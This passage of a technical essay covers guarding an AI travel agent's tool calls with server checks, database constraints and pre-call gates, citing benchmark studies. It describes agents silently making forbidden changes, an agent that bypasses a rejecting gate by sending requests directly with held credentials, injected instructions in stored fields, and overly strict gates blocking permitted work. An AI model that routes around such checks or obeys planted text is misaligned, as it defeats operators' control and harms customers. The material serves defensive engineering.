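The Model Context Protocol specification of July 28, 2026 is more formal but no more specific. It requires servers to validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but it doesn't define validation or proper access control. Its advice to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use the handle is the closest it comes to an ownership test, and that advice is in a section marked as non-binding guidance. For servers that don't authenticate callers, the same section recommends handles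 that are hard to guess and that expire, because anyone who has the handle can use it.

The Model Context Protocol specification requires each request to contain everything needed to process it, and forbids servers to rely on earlier requests to identify a client. It treats credentials as part of each request, not as a property of the connection, and lets a server offer different tools to callers with different permissions. Each request also includes a field with information about the client, but this field describes the calling software and doesn't prove the customer's identity.

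A server could therefore comply with the protocol, authenticate its callers and still accept payment 81ba3370 for the more expensive flight. This gap is partly unavoidable, because a general protocol for connecting tools can't specify what makes a flight booking valid, and a detailed rule for payments would make little sense for a weather service. The gap matters when a buyer treats compliance with the protocol as evidence that the tools are safe.

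### What a refusal should tell the agent

When the flights server refuses a call, the harness normally puts the reply into the conversation, and the model decides what to do next. A bare "error" gives the model no reason for the refusal, so it may repeat the call, give up or tell the customer something false.

The Model Context Protocol distinguishes protocol errors from tool execution errors. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for example because it named a tool that doesn't exist, and the client may show it to the model. A tool execution error reports a failed check or a broken business rule, and the client should show it to the model so that the model can correct the call. An earlier version was ambiguous about which kind of error a bad argument should produce. Model Context Protocol (2025) resolved this in November 2025 in favour of tool execution errors. The error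 message in the specification's example includes the current date and the rule that a departure date must be in the future, which is enough information for the model to fix the mistake.

But whoever controls the conversation can read the same message. Amit's attacker learns about the tools partly from verbose errors. AWS recommends that a reply describe the category of the failure and leave out internal details, such as the list of code locations that many programs print when they crash. For payments, a sensible line is to tell the agent only what the signed-in customer is entitled to know:

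| What failed | Reply to the agent | Kept for the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | The payment number has the wrong format | The text that the model sent |
| Offer expired | This offer has expired; search again | The time of expiry |
| Payment unknown, or someone else's | No payment with this number on this account | Which of the two it was |
| Amount or currency | This payment doesn't match the price of $602.24 | Both records |
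| Refunded | This payment has a refund | The refund record |
| Already used | This payment already has a booking | The earlier booking and its caller |
| Payment system down | Can't check the payment now; try later | The technical fault |

The server must give the same reply for a payment number that doesn't exist as for one that belongs to another customer. If it replied "no such payment" to the first and "not your payment" to the second, a customer could try numbers until they had a list of real ones. Long random payment numbers make this impractical, but many companies number their records in sequence.

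The wording of an error message also affects what an honest agent does. "Payment required" could lead the model to charge Ana again when it has only miscopied a digit. A safer message would be "Check the payment with get_payment before taking any more money." The message also shouldn't repeat free text from the call or stored records, since a passenger's name field could contain instructions that would then enter the conversation.

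Hiding the rules matters much less once the server enforces them. In Amit's scenario, the attacker benefits from learning that a booking needs a payment, because the model accepts a description of a payment in place of an actual payment. When the server checks the full condition, an attacker who knows every line of it still has to pay $602.24.

Refused calls are useful evidence, so the server should record more detail about them in the log than it returns in the reply. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends recording the agent's identity, the action and its parameters, whether the action was permitted or denied, a short reason for that decision, and labels that connect related events across agents and sessions. The agent must not be able to alter this record. AWS also recommends an alarm for unusual rates of failed validation. If one customer's agent submits forty unknown payment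 numbers in an hour, someone is probably guessing them. If every customer's agent starts failing on the same argument, a bad software release is the more likely cause.

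## Rules kept by the database

The checks in book_flight don't cover programs that write to the database directly. If developers build a rule into the database's structure, the database tests it on every write from any program.

### A schema for payments and bookings

The schema below is for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. Amounts are in US cents, so there is no currency column. Both tables must be in the same database because a PostgreSQL foreign key can't reference a table in another database, even one in the same cluster.

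```sql
CREATE TABLE payments (
  id           text PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id  text NOT NULL,
  offer_id     text NOT NULL,
  amount_cents integer NOT NULL CHECK (amount_cents > 0),
  status       text NOT NULL CHECK (status IN
                 ('pending', 'approved', 'declined', 'refunded'))
);

CREATE TABLE bookings (
  id           text PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id  text NOT NULL,
  offer_id     text NOT NULL,
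  price_cents  integer NOT NULL CHECK (price_cents > 0),
  payment_id   text NOT NULL UNIQUE REFERENCES payments (id)
);

CREATE FUNCTION check_status_change() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  IF (OLD.status, NEW.status) IN (('pending', 'approved'),
       ('pending', 'declined'), ('approved', 'refunded')) THEN
    RETURN NEW;
  END IF;
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'forbidden status change';
END $$;

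CREATE TRIGGER status_change BEFORE UPDATE ON payments
  FOR EACH ROW WHEN (OLD.status <> NEW.status)
  EXECUTE FUNCTION check_status_change();

ALTER TABLE payments ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_payments ON payments
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id'));
```

The word REFERENCES creates a foreign key, which requires each booking's payment number to appear in the payments table. A trigger is code the database runs whenever a certain kind of change happens, and this one compares a payment's old status with its new one. The policy at the end limits each session to one customer's payments.

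| Rule | What the database rejects | What the rule can't express |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign key | A booking with an invented payment number; deletion of a payment that has a booking | That the payment was approved, or was for this flight |
| Unique constraint | A second booking with the same payment | That several bookings may share a payment up to its total |
| Check constraint | A negative amount; a misspelt status | Anything about other rows, or about the row's earlier values |
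| Trigger on status | A change from declined to approved | That the card company really approved the payment |
| Row-level policy | An attempt by Ana's session to read or change Ben's payment | What Ana may do with her own payment |

The trigger runs only when an existing row changes, so a program could bypass it by adding a new payment already marked "approved". Ordinary database permissions can prevent this by letting only the payment service's account add rows to the table.

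Without a NOT NULL constraint on the payment number, an agent could leave it out and book any number of free flights, because the other rules let empty values through. SQL represents an empty value as NULL, meaning unknown. *SQL Constraint and Assertion*, a chapter of a guide to the SQL standard, explains that a unique constraint compares only non-null values. According to PostgreSQL's manual, a check constraint passes if its expression is true or NULL. A foreign key also skips empty values.

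Developers sometimes write a check constraint that calls a function to look up a value in another table, such as the payment's status. The manual warns that this may appear to work in simple tests but can't guarantee that the rule holds, because the other row can change later. If someone refunded the payment after the booking, the database wouldn't run the check again. The SQL standard includes assertions for rules that span several tables, but PostgreSQL doesn't implement them. Postgres Pro's *Ограничения*, a Russian edition of the manual's page on constraints, suggests a trigger when a single check is enough, made when the row is written.

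The row-level policy relies on a setting, app.customer_id, which the flights service must fill in from Ana's sign-in on each request. An agent that could send its own SQL commands could change the setting and read everyone's payments. The policy also wouldn't stop Ana from booking with Ben's payment number, because PostgreSQL doesn't apply row-level policies when it checks a foreign key.

A wider foreign key deals with this problem and several others. It compares a combination of columns, so a booking has to match the payment's owner, offer, amount and status as well as its number:

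```sql
ALTER TABLE payments ADD UNIQUE
  (id, customer_id, offer_id, amount_cents, status);
ALTER TABLE bookings ADD payment_status text NOT NULL
  DEFAULT 'approved' CHECK (payment_status = 'approved');
ALTER TABLE bookings ADD FOREIGN KEY
  (payment_id, customer_id, offer_id, price_cents, payment_status)
  REFERENCES payments
  (id, customer_id, offer_id, amount_cents, status);
```

The database now rejects a $487.50 payment for a $602.24 flight, even if the flights service doesn't compare the two amounts. The service still has to copy the right price into the booking, unless a similar foreign key ties that price to a table of offers. The database also rejects a refund while the booking exists, because changing the payment's status would leave the booking without a matching payment row. The refund tool has to remove the booking first. Neither the refund tool nor book_flight can therefore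 break the invariant "every ticket has one approved payment".

Under the stricter rule, if Ana's bank reverses the payment, the database will reject any update that records the reversal until somebody cancels the ticket, even though the money is already gone. This happens because the constraint only keeps the records consistent with each other and can't ensure that they match the bank's. The service should record the reversal and cancel the ticket in one database transaction.

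### Two tickets from one payment

Suppose the schema lacks the unique constraint on payment numbers. The flights service instead searches the bookings table for an earlier use of the payment, as its condition for book_flight requires. Ana has paid $602.24 for offer 3152fa28 with payment 6eb3f148. Two calls then arrive almost together, both from her session and both with this payment, for two different passengers:

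| Milliseconds | Request A | Request B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Reads the payment: approved, right amount | |
| 1 | | Reads the payment: approved, right amount |
| 2 | Searches for bookings with this payment: none | |
| 3 | | Searches for bookings with this payment: none |
| 4 | All checks pass; adds a booking | |
| 5 | | All checks pass; adds a booking |
| 6 | Issues the first ticket | |
| 7 | | Issues the second ticket |

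Both requests ran the right checks and got correct results, but request B's result was out of date by the time B acted on it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks a condition but acts on the result after the condition has stopped being true. The two calls overlapped, and preconditions protect an invariant only if calls run one at a time.

Requests can overlap without an attack, because a harness may run two tool calls in parallel or resend a call after a timeout. But an attacker can make the overlap much more likely by sending many requests at once. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) describes the theft that closed Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, in March 2014. The thief sent thousands of simultaneous requests to move coins between accounts, and the transfers went through before the exchange updated the balances.

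Putting the check and the write into one database transaction may not stop concurrent requests from breaking a rule. Warszawski and Bailis describe an account that holds $100. Two requests each read the balance, check that it covers a $99 withdrawal, and pay out $198 between them. This can happen even if each request runs as a transaction at a common default setting. A transaction guarantees that all of its changes take effect or none do, but a separate setting, the isolation level, determines how well it shields a request from other requests.

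### Three repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to restore the unique constraint. When request B tries to add its booking, the database makes it wait until request A has finished. B then gets an error if A succeeded, or goes ahead if A failed. The database needs an index to find duplicates, which takes some space and slows each write slightly. The service has to turn the error into a useful reply for the agent, and must add the booking before it does anything irreversible, such as asking an airline to issue the ticket. The main limitation is that the rule must have the form "at most one row with this value", which excludes rules such as letting customers use a coupon ten times.

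A conditional update handles more kinds of rule. The payments table gets an extra column, used_by, and the service claims the payment and tests it in the same command:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE payments SET used_by = 'booking-2'
  WHERE id = '6eb3f148' AND status = 'approved'
    AND used_by IS NULL;
-- if this changed no row: ROLLBACK and refuse the ticket
INSERT INTO bookings ...;
COMMIT;
```

If two of these updates try to change the same row at once, the later one waits. PostgreSQL then rechecks the WHERE clause against the changed row and, because used_by is no longer empty, changes nothing. The same method works for a gift card, with a command that subtracts $60 only if the balance is at least $60. The condition adds little work at run time, but developers must remember to include it in every program that spends a payment and to check the number of rows changed, because an update that matches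 nothing isn't an error. The flights service also needs permission to write to one column of the payments table.

The third repair is to run the original code, with its separate check and write, as a database transaction at the serializable isolation level, which is the strictest. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *SSI*, a transaction that does the right thing when it runs alone will, at this level, either do the right thing in any mix of other transactions or end with an error. In the double booking, the database would cancel one of the two requests. The service would then run it again from the start, find the other booking and refuse the request.

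The serializable level is attractive for complicated rules because developers don't have to find a constraint or a clever update for each one. But every program that touches the data has to use that level and be ready to restart its transactions. A restart would repeat anything the program had already done outside the database as part of the transaction, such as sending an email.

### What each isolation level allows

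PostgreSQL uses the Read Committed isolation level by default. Each query reads whatever other requests had committed before it began, so two queries in the same database transaction may give inconsistent results. At the next level, Repeatable Read, the whole transaction works from a snapshot taken at its start. If it tries to change a row that another transaction has changed since then, the database cancels it.

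Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, measured what these levels prevent in practice. TOKI is a design for the long-term memory of AI agents, where a new fact may contradict a stored one while several programs are writing. An appendix reports tests on PostgreSQL 17.10, with 30 runs for each combination of error and level. The errors are standard ones from database research. The examples in the table are adapted to the travel agent:

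| Error | Example | Read Committed | Repeatable Read | Serializable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost update | Two requests read a balance of $100, each subtracts $50 and each writes back $50 | Every run | No run | No run |
| Read skew | A report reads a payment before a change and its booking after it | Every run | No run | No run |
| Write skew | Two requests read the same two rows, and each changes a different one | Every run | Every run | No run |
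| Phantom | Two requests find no booking for a payment, and each adds one | Every run | Every run | No run |

The double booking is the phantom, and two tickets would still be issued if a developer moved from the default isolation level to Repeatable Read, because each request adds a new row and neither changes a row that the other has changed. The tests make the requests overlap on purpose, so errors in every run don't mean that errors are this common in ordinary traffic.

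The simpler repairs don't easily prevent write skew. Suppose Ana has a travel credit of $300 and a deposit of $300, and the agency lets either go below zero as long as the total doesn't. Two requests arrive together, and each reads both rows and finds $600. One takes $500 from the credit and the other takes $500 from the deposit. Either alone would have left $100, but together they leave −$400. A check constraint can't add up two rows, and an update that tests only its own row would miss the other. The agency could keep the total in a separate row and update that row conditionally. Otherwise it needs explicit locks on both rows or serializable isolation.

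Wang also measured how much the stricter levels slow writes when many programs write to the same record. With 16 writers, Repeatable Read and Serializable each cancelled 15 of them. The database completed about 45 writes a second at Read Committed and about 3 at the other two levels. Read Committed, the default, is worse than this comparison suggests, because many of those 45 writes overwrote each other. The test is also close to a worst case for a booking system, where most customers use different payments and so their writes rarely collide. With a single writer, the three levels were about equally fast. Wang used one PostgreSQL server, so we can't tell from these tests what would happen with data spread over several.

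The names of isolation levels don't carry over reliably from one product to another. In Warszawski and Bailis's tests, MySQL's Repeatable Read allowed lost updates that the name suggests it should prevent. They also found that Oracle's strictest level was closer to snapshot isolation than to true serializability. A developer who has read about PostgreSQL should test the database the service uses.

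### How often stores get this wrong

Warszawski and Bailis looked for race conditions in 12 popular programs for running online stores, installed on about two million websites in total. They tested three invariants: the stock count must match the orders and never fall below zero, nobody may spend a gift voucher beyond its limit, and the amount charged must equal the value of the goods in the order.

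The researchers' tool recorded the database commands that each store sent during ordinary use, one request at a time, and identified which ones could cause errors if they interleaved. The researchers then attacked their own installations by sending requests in quick succession. For eight of the successful attacks, they had added a 200-millisecond delay between the store and its database, which made a collision easier.

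"ACIDRain" reports 22 attacks on e-commerce programs: nine on stock, eight on vouchers and five on shopping carts. In a cart attack, the shopper pays for a pen while adding a laptop to the cart in another request. The store charges for the pen and records an order for both. Only one program, Spree, had none of the flaws.

Weak isolation allowed five of the 22 attacks, and a stricter isolation level would prevent these where the database offers one. The other 17 were possible because developers had put the check and the write in separate database transactions or hadn't used transactions at all, so even perfect isolation wouldn't have prevented them. Magento's code locked the stock row before changing it, but read the stock level for the check before the database transaction began.

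These numbers are a reason to use a constraint wherever one can express the rule. A unique constraint on payment numbers works even if the developer has put the transaction's boundaries in the wrong place, whereas serializable isolation protects only the operations inside the transaction.

Warszawski and Bailis reported 18 of the flaws, and developers had confirmed seven by the time the study appeared. One Magento user replied that a sale had left a real shop with a stock of −14. An OpenCart developer told the two researchers to use their brains and closed the reports.

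Many developers write their own locks or checks instead of relying on database transactions. *Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions* examined 91 cases of this in eight popular web applications, including three for online stores. It found errors in 53 cases, and 28 had severe consequences, such as charging customers the wrong amount. Badly built or badly used locks were the most common cause. In Spree, some code locked a row outside any database transaction, so the database released the lock as soon as the command finished. In Mastodon, a social network, a lock could expire before the work it protected was done, and deleted posts reappeared in followers' timelines.

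Spree had nine of the severe cases, although it was the one program that had passed the earlier tests. Those tests covered only three invariants and the most common paths through each program. Spree's developers had protected the request handlers that return web pages, but not a second set that did the same work and returned JSON, a format meant for other programs. This flaw matters particularly for agents because they are more likely to use the JSON handlers.

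The developers often had reasons for doing the work by hand. Ten of the 91 cases had to coordinate several requests from the same user, and holding a database transaction open across requests can make other users wait. Eight cases involved data outside the database. Hand-made locks were also up to 1.3 times as fast when many requests competed for the same data. But where applications used the version checks built into their database libraries, the study found no errors in those checks.

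Similar flaws remain common. Chen, Kwon and Lee (*RACEDB*, 2025) tested 14 web applications with a tool that also follows values through the application's code, so it can connect a read from one table with a write to another. It found 39 exploitable or harmful races, 18 of them new, and 16 of the 39 were still in the newest versions of the applications. The tool's 106 reports also included 43 real races that did no apparent harm and 24 false alarms.

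In one of the new cases, a customer of a store that runs CE Phoenix Cart logs in to two accounts in two browsers and enters the same single-use coupon in both. The code counts earlier uses in one query and records the new use in a later one, so both orders get the discount. In another case, a Zen Cart customer with $100 of credit sends $50 to each of two accounts at the same moment. Both gifts arrive, but the sender still has $50. A conditional update on the balance would prevent this.

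### The gap while an agent thinks

In all of these stores, ordinary code ran the check and the write, usually within milliseconds of each other. When an agent calls get_payment and then book_flight, the model has to read the first result and write the second call before the booking can run. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average delay of 1.77 seconds with GPT-4o. The delay can be minutes if the agent does other work first or waits for the customer to confirm.

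Accidental conflicts become more common as the gap gets longer. If conflicting changes to a record arrive at random, at an average rate of λ, the chance that at least one falls within a gap of length g is 1 − e^(−λg). At one such change an hour, the chance is about one in 700,000 for a gap of 5 milliseconds, one in 2,000 for 1.77 seconds and 8% for five minutes. An attacker, who doesn't depend on chance, has to flood the server with requests to exploit a gap of milliseconds but can ask for a refund by hand during a gap of five minutes.

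Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench to study this problem (the name abbreviates "time of check to time of use"). It consists of 66 tasks from an existing test environment for agents, covering banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The researchers judged by hand that 56 of the tasks could involve a harmful gap, because one tool call reads something and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. They tried three countermeasures:

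- A model rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor watches for risky pairs of tool calls, which a model has picked out from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- A "tool fuser" combines a risky pair into one tool, so that the model doesn't have to think between the two calls.

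With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three of the 66 tasks. The paper doesn't explain why only 12% of the runs were vulnerable when 55 of the plans had been. The benchmark has no attacker, so a run counts as vulnerable if a change could have done harm.

The fused tools had a much clearer effect on the delay, reducing it from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The paper describes them as atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen between their steps. But if a fused tool simply makes the two old calls one after the other, another request can still run between them, and the whole double booking in the timeline above took less than 0.08 seconds.

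The gap closes completely only if the server checks and writes in one protected operation, as the conditional update does. Suppose Ana's agent calls get_payment at 10:00, Ana gets a refund at 10:02, and the agent calls book_flight at 10:03. The server tests the payment's status in the same command that claims it, so it refuses to issue the ticket regardless of what get_payment returned at 10:00. The agent can still use get_payment to plan its work or answer Ana's questions. The wider foreign key also blocks a refund that arrives just after the booking.

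This protection covers only the facts that the operation tests. If the agent chose the flight because Ana's calendar was free, and a colleague then added a meeting, the server would still issue a paid ticket for a flight she can't take. According to *Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions*, the forum program Discourse handles a similar problem by sending a version number with the text of a post and rejecting an edit if the number has changed by the time the edit comes back. A booking tool could require the calendar's version number in the same way, but its developers would have to know in advance that the choice of flight depended on the calendar.

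## Gates that check a call before it runs

Constraints and protected updates don't help the company behind the travel agent if an airline runs the flights service and its database. But the company controls the harness, which can run a gate before passing on each of the model's calls.

### The gate as a function

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function with three inputs and two possible results:

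`g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject`

The gate function only reads data and doesn't call another model. Several gates can run in a fixed order, and the first rejection ends the check. The agent then receives the reason instead of a tool result. If no gate rejects the call, it goes to the tool unchanged.

A first attempt at a payment gate for the travel agent might look like this in Python:

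```python
def payment_gate(tool, args, db):
    if tool != "book_flight":
        return "allow"
    payment = db.payments[args["payment"]]
    offer = db.offers[args["offer"]]
    if payment.amount_cents != offer.price_cents:
        return "reject: this payment doesn't match the price"
    # the other conditions for book_flight go here
    return "allow"
```

The records in `db` come from wherever the agency can read them, such as its payment provider's ledger and the airline's list of offers.

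A gate can only apply rules that a program can check using the call and the records. If the policy allows refunds "in exceptional circumstances", somebody has to judge whether the circumstances are exceptional.

### Permissive and self-enforcing tools

Whether a gate is useful depends on what the tool already checks. A permissive tool runs any well-formed call, even one the operator's policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues give the example of an airline tool, cancel_reservation, that checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the fare doesn't allow cancellation. A self-enforcing tool checks the call against the policy. Their example is a retail tool that cancels an order only if it is still pending and the reason is valid, and otherwise returns an error.

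When an agent makes a forbidden call to the retail tool, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. The airline tool runs the same kind of call and leaves a wrong state without showing an error. A gate in front of the airline tool prevents this, but a gate in front of the retail tool only repeats a check that the tool already makes.

A tool can enforce some rules but not others. Varda's book_flight requires a live offer but accepts any payment number in the right format. An operator who can't read the service's code could find such gaps by sending forbidden calls from a test account.

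### Failing open and failing closed

The payment gate above has a serious bug. If `db.payments` is an ordinary Python dictionary, looking up a payment number that isn't in it raises an exception, so an invented number would crash the gate before it compared anything.

When a gate crashes, a harness that fails open lets the call through, and one that fails closed rejects it. Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open so that a bug in a gate couldn't block legitimate calls. That is reasonable in an experiment, but with this payment gate, Varda's attacker would get the free ticket because the payment didn't exist. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to look for inputs that crash the gate.

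Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built *LEANGUARD*, a gate that fails closed, meaning that it allows a call only if every relevant condition evaluates without an error. Developers write its rules in Lean 4, a language in which they can also prove statements about their programs. LEANGUARD distinguishes a condition that is false from one that it couldn't evaluate, which matters for rules that contain "not". Suppose a booking requires that the payment has not been refunded. If the refund record is missing and the program treats "has been refunded" as false, then "has not been refunded" becomes true, and the booking passes that check despite the missing record.

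An operator can choose separately for each tool, and might fail closed for tickets and refunds but open for meal preferences.

### Ways round the gate

LEANGUARD's guarantee holds only if the facts the gate receives match the real records and every call with consequences passes through the gate. The second condition fails if the agent holds credentials for the service and has a general tool, such as a command line, that can use them. The agent could then send a booking request straight to the airline. This can happen without an attacker, because a model whose call was just rejected may try another way to finish the task.

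The usual remedy is to give the credentials to the gate and keep them out of the agent's environment. The gate attaches them after it has allowed a call, so a request the agent sends directly to the airline has no credentials. General tools still need care because a gate may be unable to predict their effects. LEANGUARD rejects calls by default when it can't predict what a tool will do, as with shell commands. These made up 13% of the calls it stopped in tests with prompt injection.

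Some gates are only advisory. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang and colleagues describe a program that removes the first unauthorised change after each customer message and tells the agent which step is missing. It then lets further calls through until the customer writes again, so an agent that ignores the advice and repeats the call will succeed. This may be enough to guide a cooperative model, but it won't stop one that has accepted a false story.

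A gate also checks only the call, not what the tool does with it. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool that is described as writing a file but whose code also sends the file's size to a metrics service. No rule about the arguments would reveal this.

### Four gates on an airline benchmark

Reddy and colleagues measured how gates affect an agent on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. It attempted each task five times with gates and five times without, for 250 runs in each condition.

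Without gates, the agent succeeded in 29.6% of runs. In 78% of the failed runs, it silently left the system in a wrong state. Results also varied between runs, and the agent completed only 8% of tasks in all five.

The four gates applied these rules:

- Cancel a reservation only if its fare, timing, insurance and flown segments allow it.
- Don't charge the wrong price for bags or remove bags against the policy.
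- Don't change the number of passengers.
- Don't change a record that the agent hasn't read in this session.

With the gates, success rose by 12.4 percentage points to 42.0% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 4.0 to 21.2). The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. In a repeat of the experiment with 15 new runs of each task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected a call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The other 24 tasks improved by 5 points, which could be chance.

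A stronger model, gpt-5.2, went from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is much less certain, because Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Gates rejected calls in 43 of the 250 runs, which they take as proof that gpt-5.2 still attempts forbidden changes. Some of these rejections may have been mistakes, though, because the agent did worse than before on three tasks where gates rejected calls.

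The researchers also audited the gates one by one, together with a fifth that they had left out of the main set. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the call:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct | Wrong | Change in success when removed from the set of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 points |
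| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 points |
| Basic economy (left out) | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

The baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 cases.

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the 12-point gain to the cancellation gate. It was the only gate whose removal lowered success, but the drop was only 2 points, less than one would expect if the gate produced most of the gain. Removing the passenger gate raised success even though that gate had never wrongly blocked a call, so these small differences may be mostly noise.

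### A lying customer and a stubborn agent

In task 48, the customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16. The gate looks up the facts in the database, so the customer's false claim doesn't affect it. A firmer instruction wouldn't have helped, because the model had the rule but the wrong facts about the booking.

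In task 39, the gate repeatedly rejected the agent's calls, and the agent failed in all five runs because it never found a permitted plan. A gate can prevent a wrong change, but the agent still has to find the right one. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate designed to break such loops. After flagging a call a second time, it tells the agent to reply to the customer and not to call the tool again.

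Reddy and colleagues also tried gates where they expected no benefit. On eight retail tasks, where the tools enforce many of the rules themselves, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 without the gates to 37 of 64 with them. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and most of it came from a bug that made one gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On a general function-calling benchmark, a gate that checked calls against the tools' schemas rejected nothing in 200 entries.

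### What other experiments found

The researchers didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the instructions, or asking the model to review its plan, would have produced the same gain. Each rejection also came with a reason, so part of the gain may come from the message rather than the block. The researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, and the replication used new runs but no new tasks. They found a benefit only in the airline domain.

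Sankar and colleagues tested how the message an agent gets after a blocked call affects its success, using five Qwen models on the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench. Without a gate, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. With LEANGUARD, this fell to 68.9% when the message included only the fact that the call had not run, and to 70.9% when it also included the broken rule and a hint. The explanation helped four of the five models. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without the gate and none with it.

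The choice of tasks probably explains some of the difference from Reddy's result. Retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, so a gate there has fewer silent errors to prevent but can still interfere with legitimate work.

A less favourable result comes from the same airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues used. Kang and colleagues tried ToolGuard, a set of code checks derived from the written policy, with an agent based on GPT 5.4:

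| Tasks | Without checks | With ToolGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent must refuse a forbidden change | 86.5% | 96.9% |
| The agent must make a permitted change | 43.3% | 21.2% |
| All 50 tasks | 64.0% | 57.5% |

The checks made the agent better at refusing but halved its success on legitimate changes. This result and the audit of the baggage gate suggest that the benefit depends heavily on how accurate the rules are.

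None of these agents used the strongest models of late 2026, and published tests of gates with those models are hard to find. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tests enforcement at the tool boundary with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, among others. *Permission Denied* (2026) includes Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but it evaluates coding agents in restricted environments. If newer models attempt fewer forbidden calls, gates should help less on average, but they would still stop the forbidden calls that remain.

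### Rules about order and history

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. A shop may require the agent to identify a customer before it opens an order, but the order's record doesn't show whether that happened. To check such a rule, the gate needs a trace, a list of the earlier calls and their results.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for such rules. Its two main conditions work like this:

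```
Before(A, c1, B, c2):  for every call of tool A that meets c1,
                       an earlier call of tool B meets c2
After(A, c1, B, c2):   for every call of tool A that meets c1,
                       a later call of tool B meets c2
```

The condition c2 can compare the two calls. In the shop's rule, A opens an order and B looks up a customer by email. The lookup must have found the customer who owns the order. For the travel agent, a Before condition could require that get_payment has returned an approved payment with the same number that book_flight now uses.

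After conditions, which require something to happen after a call, are harder to enforce. Suppose the agent must send a receipt after it charges a card. When it makes the charge, no check can determine whether the receipt will follow. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that checks whether they can all be true together. The charge passes because the agent could still send the receipt. Agent-C can't force the agent to send it, but if the agent tries to finish without doing so, the formulas can no longer all be true and Agent-C ends the session with an error.

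The trace may also lack facts a rule needs, so Agent-C lets rules query the tools' data through read-only functions supplied by the tool developers. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal. The policy in the model's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, a state query compared the refund's destination with the order's original payment method, and the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

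The encoded rule is looser than the policy. It accepts any payment number that contains the text "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the tool or another rule checks this, an invented gift card would pass.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench and on 17 hostile tasks for each domain, in which the customer wants something forbidden. The figures show results without and with Agent-C:

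| Model and domain | Ordinary runs that followed the rules | Ordinary tasks completed within the rules | Hostile runs in which the customer succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |

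Smaller models gained more. Qwen3-32B's success rate on ordinary retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%, although the average time per task across the two domains increased from 333 to 480 seconds.

Agent-C's 100% scores are nearly automatic, because it blocks any call that breaks an encoded rule and is then scored against those same rules. The scores also wouldn't reveal a badly encoded rule. *NOMOS* (2026), a study of another gate, avoids this problem by scoring its agents against rules written separately from the ones the gate enforces. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, which is rarely true of a live booking system.

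A gate can enforce a rule about earlier events only if it has a trustworthy record of them, but a customer's consent often exists only as a sentence in the chat. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, whose policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change. In 52.5% of the runs, the customer gave permission in the chat before the change, but none of the 26 tools recorded an approval. Kamath and colleagues added a tool with which the agent records that the customer has agreed, though a fooled agent could call it without any agreement. LEANGUARD's stricter design has the customer confirm on a trusted screen, and each confirmation is valid only once, for that exact proposal.

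A gate that runs only before changes will also miss rules about steps that change nothing. When a telecom agent helps a customer repair a phone connection, the policy sets the order of the questions and instructions, and the agent may never make a change itself. Kang and colleagues found that 54.0% of the requirements in τ²-bench's telecom policy concern such ordered steps, compared with 4.7% in the airline policy. In telecom, a guard that checked only changes raised success from just 38.4% to 40.6%. *PolicyGuide*, in which a second model follows the whole procedure, raised it to 86.6%, though the model's judgments lack the certainty of a fixed rule.

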